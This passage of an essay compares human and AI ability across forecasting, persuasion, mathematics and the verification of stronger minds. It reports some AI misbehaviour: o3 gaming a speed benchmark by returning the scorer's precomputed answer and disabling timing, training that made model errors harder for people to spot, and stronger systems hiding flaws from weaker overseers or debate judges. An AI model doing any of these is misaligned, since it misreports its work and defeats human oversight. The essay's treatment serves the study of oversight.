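| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would be a tie. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.3 means about 1% less.

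The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance. They did better in the individual rankings, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Metaculus compared the teams in spring on 99 questions about subjects from elections to company news and sport, so the comparison tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics only indirectly.

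AI is also catching up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. In March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored 80.3 on questions taken from prediction markets and the best AI entrant scored 75.8, on a scale where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect foresight. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had moved slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median on those questions. Overall, the institute couldn't statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters.

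Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, which the superforecasters made mostly alone and with little updating. The objection is good, and it matters especially here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

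Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. In an earlier test, the correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen was 0.994. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price they were shown. This could mean that prices are already close to the irreducible error, or that some forecasters are slightly better than the market but have answered too few questions to prove it.

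On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth in this summer's contest. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. In the spring contest, an AI from the forecasting company Preseen had come third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and each contest covers only about four months, so it can't test forecasts over several years.

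Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore held so far, since no AI has clearly beaten a current team of trained forecasters. Their explanation, that people are near the limit, is much less certain. If so, the bots' scores should level off close to the Pros' over the next few seasons, but two near-ties can't show whether that is happening.

The way AI caught up also weakens their claim that speed rarely matters. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future that speed is the machines' main advantage. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. A large enough human team could do the same research, but it would cost far more, and for many questions the answer would come too late.

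AI may still be weaker at forecasts that help people make decisions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about 2025 in which AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions. Researchers who spoke to its author in 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, but had no recent measurements.

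### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make "the same prediction" for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The largest relevant experiments are the four in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Other participants had a neutral chat about something else, which gave the researchers a baseline. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it:

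| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were in a good position to do well. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate analysis, this reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

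The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited its speed and length to be similar to a person's, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Its ordinary replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

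These results count against the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasion. They also give another example of speed mattering outside games. But they don't test people with tools, because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap. The AI's advantage was also mostly short-lived. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

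In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Donating money is a poor test of acting against self-interest, even though it costs the donor something, because many people want to help children and are glad afterwards that they gave. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in 2025 to an earlier test in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, noting that people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction is about requests that people would have good reason to refuse, and a donation of 21 pence is weak evidence about those.

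Fraud is a closer test of the second prediction. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a dangerous link, to volunteers who had agreed to receive marketing emails for a study. 54% of recipients clicked the link in AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but the study had only 101 participants and used models that are now old. Deceiving someone about where a link leads is also different from persuading them to do something they know will harm them. The prediction may remain hard to check, because researchers can't ethically run the most direct test, in which an AI tries to talk people into seriously harmful choices.

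### What a person adds to a stronger AI

Experiments show that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone, so Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison may not hold where machines are better than unaided people. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better than people, while combining the two usually helped when people were better. Teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on creating things such as text or images, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

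The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, but there is a simple reason to expect the pattern to continue. Suppose that a person checking an AI's answers corrects 60% of its mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. The results for 1,000 answers would be:

| AI's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking |
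|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 70% | 84.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 98% | 94.3% |

The person is equally skilled in both rows. Their checking makes the weaker AI's answers much more accurate but the stronger AI's less accurate, because the stronger AI makes few mistakes for them to fix and gives many correct answers that they might wrongly change. With these numbers, checking stops helping once the AI is wrong less than about 8% of the time. In practice, it could stop helping at a higher error rate, because a better AI's remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice.

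Medical trials show something similar. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, while doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In a 2025 trial of decisions about treatment and care, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone.

Better teamwork can recover much of the loss. In another 2025 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases separately, then had the AI summarise where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with ordinary resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. Adding a doctor did not clearly improve on the AI alone in any of these three trials.

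A weaker partner can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, an AI says 76% and a person says 60%. Their average is 68%, which is closer than either forecast, even though the person's forecast was worse than the AI's. If the person had also been too high, at 90%, the average would have been 83% and the AI would have done better alone. Including too many weak forecasters can also make a team's forecasts worse. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 results, the ten best bots almost tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

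People can also contribute information that the AI doesn't have. The medical trials used written cases, so somebody had already questioned the patient, noticed the relevant symptoms and ordered the tests. A doctor in a clinic has to do all of that before an AI can suggest a diagnosis, and the trials didn't measure this work.

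## Whether humans could understand a much more capable mind

People who work with a stronger AI can direct it better if they understand its reasons. Clifford Sosin, quoted by Noahpinion, wrote that people had been told to expect a machine whose thoughts were as far beyond theirs as his own are beyond his dog's. A dog can't understand a mortgage, however slowly someone explains it. If a superintelligence only thought faster than people, they could understand any one of its ideas by spending longer on it, but extra time wouldn't help if some of its ideas were beyond human understanding in the same way.

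### The case for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for a limit on human understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a truth or theory if the mind's makeup prevents it from ever grasping that truth or theory. McGinn points out that monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human minds are products of biology too, so he sees no reason why they should be able to grasp everything. He adds that something can be real even if a mind is closed to it, as electrons are real even though monkeys can't think about them.

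McGinn applied this argument to consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that people can't form a concept of that property. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain tissue by examining a brain, but neither method shows them how the two are connected. A mind built differently might find the explanation easy.

In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions into problems, which people can approach with ideas they understand fairly well, and mysteries, which are as obscure now as when they were first asked. He expects some mysteries to be permanent, because a brain that forms certain kinds of ideas easily will be bad at forming others. For example, he says a rat can learn many mazes but could never learn one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

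The comparison with animals makes it likely that people have limits of this kind, but it can't show where the limits are. A long failure to answer a question isn't good evidence that the answer is beyond us either. In 1800 nobody could explain how children inherit their parents' features, and the question would have looked like a mystery in Chomsky's sense. The comparison with rats is also imperfect because people can write things down and follow rules they don't yet understand.

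### What pen and paper can do

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. If our brains are too slow or hold too little to understand something, we can use computers, just as people have long used pencil and paper. Deutsch thinks that claiming something would remain beyond us even with unlimited speed and memory amounts to saying that the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, a superintelligence could have more speed and memory than people, but people could still understand anything it thought.

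In 1936, Alan Turing designed an abstract computer by analysing what a human clerk does with a pencil, paper and a fixed set of rules. Any computer program breaks down into steps that simple, so a person with enough paper and patience could carry it out. If a superintelligence is a program, a person could in principle work through every step of its thinking.

In practice, nobody could get far working through a large AI model's calculations by hand. A DeepSeek model does about 74 billion calculations to generate each token. Yampolskiy suggests asking whether a task would fit into 120 years, a generous estimate of a human lifetime, to test whether people could learn it. Someone who did one calculation a second for sixteen hours a day would finish about 2.5 billion in that time, so a single token would take about 29 lifetimes.

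Even with unlimited time, a person working through a superintelligence's program by hand might understand nothing about what it was doing. In a 1980 thought experiment, John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand language. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese, but they agree that the person doesn't. The person working through the superintelligence's program would be in the same position, and might finish a calculation that designed a new drug without knowing that it had anything to do with medicine.

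Yampolskiy quotes another example from Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if a surgeon scrambled their order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see normally. A person with a list of the changes could eventually work out on paper what was in front of them, one point of light at a time, but they still wouldn't be seeing it.

Deutsch can reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so a brain with enough extra memory could run the program that produces it. But Searle's example shows that working through that program on paper wouldn't be enough for understanding. The extra memory would have to become part of the person's thinking, and nobody knows whether that is possible or how much of the original person would remain. Nobody has proved a result for explanation like the one Turing proved for computation.

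Some proofs are already too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether they could colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all had the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The computer's proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years.

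Most people can understand the question, and the method was to split it into a huge number of cases and check each one, but nobody can explain why the limit is 7,825. Deutsch could fairly answer that the proof contains no explanation, so a faster mind might read all of it and still not know why. A real explanation that took longer than a lifetime to learn would be a stronger counterexample, and mathematicians may already be close to having one. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred authors more than 10,000 pages, and few people, if any, have read them all.

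### Stating a theory and finding it intuitive

Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis argue in *The End of Science?* (2020) that people who believe in closure often confuse two limits. A mind may be unable to state a theory at all, as a rat can't state anything about prime numbers, or it may be able to state the theory, calculate with it and test it, but never find it intuitive. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although nobody can picture a particle that has no definite position.

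The same distinction applies to François Chollet's remark, quoted by Yampolskiy, that humans are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions. That is true if handling them means picturing them, but mathematicians still prove theorems about four-dimensional spaces, because algebra works the same way whether or not anyone can picture the shape.

Boudry and his colleagues also stress that scientists don't rely on their brains alone. They use instruments to detect things their senses can't, notation to record more than they could remember, and the help of colleagues who each know a different part of the subject. This weakens McGinn's comparison with rats and monkeys, which can't extend their minds in this way, but it doesn't prove that people can extend theirs without limit.

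If a superintelligence is a computer, people could write down anything it thinks, so the strongest kind of cognitive closure looks unlikely. A weaker kind is still possible. A good explanation groups ideas under names so that the learner never has to relate more than about four unfamiliar things at once. Some of a superintelligence's ideas might not divide up this way, or might take centuries to explain if they did. Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster and thinking better makes little difference here, because people would be unable to follow those ideas in either case. Other ideas may be very hard to find but easy enough to follow once found. The machine would be better at discovering these, but people could still understand and use them.

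Nobody can say yet how a superintelligence's ideas would divide between these two groups. But programs already far exceed people in a few fields, and researchers can measure how much people learn from these programs.

### Learning from game programs

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a single human game, so it could have represented the game in a way completely foreign to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the program. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so their results can't show how much else AlphaZero had learned.

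Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what was missing from human chess. Their method had four main steps:

1. They collected positions where AlphaZero's search had found one line of play clearly better than another.
2. They searched the program's internal numbers for a pattern that was stronger along the better line than along the worse one. Each such pattern was a possible concept.
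3. They kept the patterns that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.
4. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

They then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They learned from examples alone, because nobody had named the concepts or explained them in words.

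The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's choices. On a test of, say, 16 positions, a player could easily improve from six right answers to eight by luck. The選 selection of concepts is a bigger problem. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "not beyond human grasp", but the researchers had already removed every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. Some of those may have been meaningless patterns, and others may have been good ideas that were too hard to teach. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge, but not how much.

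Go provides a far larger sample. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues, including Griffiths and van Opheusden, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller difference meant a better decision. Professionals made markedly better decisions after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

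This improvement could come from understanding or from memory. Professionals now study with programs at home, and a player can copy a strong opening without knowing why it is strong. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where memorised moves help most. But a memorised sequence is useful only until the opponent departs from it, after which the player has to understand its purpose. Whichever explains more of the improvement, most of the gap between professionals and programs remains, since the best professionals still need a head start of two or three stones against the strongest programs.

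### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians' accounts don't support Fortune's (2026) description of AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow".

The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. According to the conjecture, no two points anywhere could then land in the same place, and another map of the same type would undo the first. Alpöge's map turns x,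 y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Readers can check this by substitution. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with proof-checking software. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

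Checking the map was easy, but understanding why it works took longer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) wrote that it looked at first "like a massive miracle". A map of this size has 360 coefficients to choose, 120 for each of its three formulas. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force could find such a map.

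Tao's explanation, on his blog What's new, starts with the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. That is why three points can land in the same place. But if we know that the linear factor was t − 1, and the cubic then changes very slightly, its roots will still be close to 1, 2 and 3, and the one near 1 must belong to the linear factor. Nearby pairs therefore never give the same product, as long as the two factors have no root in common and we fix their scale.

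This multiplication map involves too many dimensions to be a counterexample, so Tao restricted it to a three-dimensional slice. The slice looks complicated, but a change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the restricted map then becomes essentially Alpöge's map. Tao could verify this step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

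He wrote that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. *Brute intelligence*, an essay, quotes from his published conversation with ChatGPT. He asked why the map scaled its variables in a particular way, and why a determinant in five dimensions stayed simple after he had cut the problem down to three. With the second question, he also described the more complicated calculation he would have expected. He was using the AI to find out where his own expectations had failed, which requires knowing a great deal of mathematics.

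Other explanations followed quickly. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao then extended the construction to every higher dimension, with help from Claude Fable 5. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) gave a coordinate-free explanation, including a condition for which slices work. It also credits Andy Jiang with a geometric explanation the day after Alpöge's post. Jiang too had used AI to find his explanation.

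Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether someone could have found the counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) begins with the polynomial x + x²y + x³z. It factors into x and 1 + xy + x²z, and no formula in a map that can be undone factors like that. He would therefore have a counterexample if he could find two more formulas that made the determinant constant. He made the simplest choice at each step, solved the equations that followed, and arrived at Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables.

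Van den Essen's derivation uses only elementary mathematics, so people can clearly understand the idea. It is weaker evidence that they would have found it, because he chose his starting polynomial after seeing Alpöge's map and after a former student had pointed out that the map's third formula factors. He also writes that he at first assumed it was too much to hope that an even simpler polynomial, x + x²y, could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample, although his own result later showed that it can.

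Mathematicians disagree about what the AI contributed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who said that checking all the possible polynomials is hard for people but not for machines. On that account, Fable's main advantage was speed. Tao's count of the coefficients makes a blind search unlikely, so if Fable searched, it must have had a good way to choose where to look. Van den Essen says Alpöge's announcement didn't make clear how he had found the example, so other mathematicians couldn't tell from it whether the model had started from an idea like Tao's or found the map by trial and error.

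The case is encouraging, but it was an easy test of human understanding. The counterexample fits on three lines, and specialists had spent decades developing the concepts they needed to explain it. Several of them also used AI to help explain it. A correct proof thousands of pages long, built on concepts no mathematician had used before, would be a much harder test.

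## How people can judge a mind more capable than their own

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky wrote that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants might not see much of a difference either. The chimpanzee would miss the difference because it can't follow any of Einstein's work, whereas a far more capable descendant could follow all of it and still think him only slightly cleverer than other people.

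Chimpanzees recognise ability when it gets them something they want. In 2006 Alicia Melis and colleagues put food on a tray that two chimpanzees had to pull in together, and let one of them choose its partner by unlocking a door. Chimpanzees that had already worked with both candidates mostly chose the one who was better at the task. They didn't have to know why that partner did better, because they could see whether the food arrived. Chimpanzees can't judge Einstein's ability this way, because his physics produced no result that they could see and wanted.

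In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning studied a milder version of the problem in people. They gave students a grammar test and later invited back 17 from the lowest-scoring quarter and 19 from the highest. Each graded five other students' tests. The high scorers' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The low scorers' average was 0.37, so they could see some of the difference in ability, but less than the high scorers could.

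The study is better known for finding that the lowest quarter of students, who scored around the 10th percentile on average, guessed that they were above the 60th. Statisticians have pointed out that much of this pattern would appear even if poor performers had no less insight into their own ability than everyone else. If everyone guessed the 60th percentile, whatever their ability, the lowest quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, and the highest quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would underestimate themselves by 27.5. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people in 2020 with methods that avoid this problem, and found little sign of the effect for intelligence.

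That criticism doesn't affect the grading result, because Kruger and Dunning compared the grades with scores they already knew. But the result comes from only 36 people, and it depends on the students having to rely on their own knowledge of grammar. Anyone with an answer key could have graded the tests perfectly, and people judging a mind more capable than their own need some substitute for that key.

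### Judging by results

A chess player who loses every game can tell that the opponent is better without understanding the opponent's moves. If two players were equally good and never drew, the chance of a particular one winning ten games in a row would be about one in a thousand.

The same evidence can support a prediction that a more capable agent will succeed, even when people can't predict what it will do. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know exactly what the character would think of next.

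Suppose a spectator can guess a chess program's next move one time in three. The chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in 12 quintillion, yet the spectator can be almost certain that the program will beat the world champion. That confidence comes from knowing the program's record and its goal. If somebody had secretly set the program to lose, it would use its skill to lose, and the prediction would fail. A judge who is unsure of a system's goal therefore can't infer from its ability that it will do what the judge wants.

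Results are less useful for judging skill when luck affects them. In the earlier example of events with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 Brier points a question, but luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09 on any one question. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions. Metaculus used only 99 questions to compare its bots and Pros in spring 2026.

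Outcomes can also come too late to help people judge an AI's advice. Someone comparing two AI systems' advice on pension policy might have to wait thirty years, and would then see what happened under only one of the two policies.

A capable system may also get a good result without doing the work. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Asked to write a faster program, o3 wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed, and switched off a feature the software needed to time the program correctly. A judge who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was an excellent programmer.

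### Finding and checking

To find the factors of 8,051, someone could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime number until one works. The 23rd attempt, 83, succeeds. A cleverer person might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49:

90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

A person can check a number's two proposed factors with one multiplication, without knowing how they were found. The gap in difficulty between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

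Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets people check many more claims. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Anyone who trusts the kernel can trust a proof of any length without reading it.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof runs to about 17 million lines. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its main library, certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge did not fully understand the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard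 was nevertheless 98 or 99% sure it was correct.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. A file could state, for example, that every whole number above 5 and below 4 is prime. Lean would accept a proof, because no such number exists. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version already in the library. Checking the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, and people can do it without being as good at mathematics as whoever found the proof.

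Many important claims can't be checked quickly. To confirm that a chess move is the best, a player has to consider the replies to it and to every alternative. A reviewer can show that a program is unsafe by pointing to one flaw, but failing to find a flaw proves little if the author is better at hiding flaws than the reviewer is at finding them. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times points out, so scientists there have to test an unexplained answer in the laboratory or on patients.

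Even in mathematics, nobody knows how much harder it generally is to find a solution than to check one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, finding solutions to those problems is easier than most computer scientists thought, though it could still be far harder than checking them.

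### Questioning a stronger mind

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali, Charles Rackoff and other computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she always knows. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. By repeating the test, he can become almost certain of a difference he can't see.

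Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved in 1990 that this kind of questioning lets a verifier with a modest amount of time confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory. This is true even if solving the problem would take longer than the age of the universe. "Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in Hex, a board game, on a board of any size.

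The verifier turns a prover's claim into statements about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover falsely says that two such polynomials are the same, and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from a billion, the verifier has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of missing the false claim.

The proof applies only to claims with an exact mathematical form. Nobody can translate "this treatment will help this patient" into polynomials.

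In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser version for ordinary questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides who has won. Suppose one answer depends on ten claims, each claim on ten more, and so on for five levels. The judge could never check all 100,000 claims at the bottom. But if one is false, the opposing system can point to the branch that contains it at each level, and the judge then has to examine only that one claim.

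"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

More recent experiments on weaker judges have had mixed results. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from AI advisers. People were about 10% more accurate when they heard two advisers argue opposite sides than when they heard only one, who might be arguing for the wrong side. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

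Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between an AI overseer and the system it oversees widens. They estimated in 2025 that an overseer rated 400 points below the other system on a general scale for AI models would succeed in 51.7% of debates, but only 10% of the time when the stronger system was trying to hide a deliberate flaw in a program. These figures come from a few artificial games, but they suggest that a weak judge's success depends heavily on the task.

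AI judges also need something like an answer key. Michael Krumdick and colleagues found in 2025 that models were bad at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. A small model given a good reference answer agreed with human experts more often than GPT-4o did using its own answer. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes tend to become more alike as models become more capable. This makes a panel of AI judges less independent than it looks.

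Questioning fails if an error is more convincing than the correction. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval didn't make its answers more accurate but did make its mistakes harder to notice. People who had only a few minutes for each question accepted the model's wrong answers more often after it was trained this way, by about 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 points on programming problems.

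A second debater doesn't always solve this problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the argument contains an error but can't point to it, so the judge hears a detailed argument answered only by a vague objection. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this in theory. Their result assumes that the answer never depends on tiny differences in how likely each step is, which may not be true of many real arguments.

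### When models outgrow the answer key

Most evidence about AI capabilities comes from tests that people have written. These tests come with answer keys, so the people using them don't have to be experts. The tests work well until models become about as reliable as the answer keys.

Suppose that a test has 100 problems and that five of the official answers are wrong. The table assumes that a model's answers never match a wrong official answer by accident:

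| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it really solves | 10 | 98 |
| Wrong answers that the key rejects | 90 | 2 |
| Right answers that the key rejects | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Score | 9.5% | 93.1% |

The faulty key hardly affects the weaker model's score, but about seven in ten of the stronger model's rejected answers are correct. A perfect model would score only 95%, and a higher score would suggest that a model had memorised the key's wrong answers.

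In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI reported that its update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though experts had written the problems. Some of these errors may not have made the official answer wrong, but nobody could have confidently interpreted a score near 100% on the old version.

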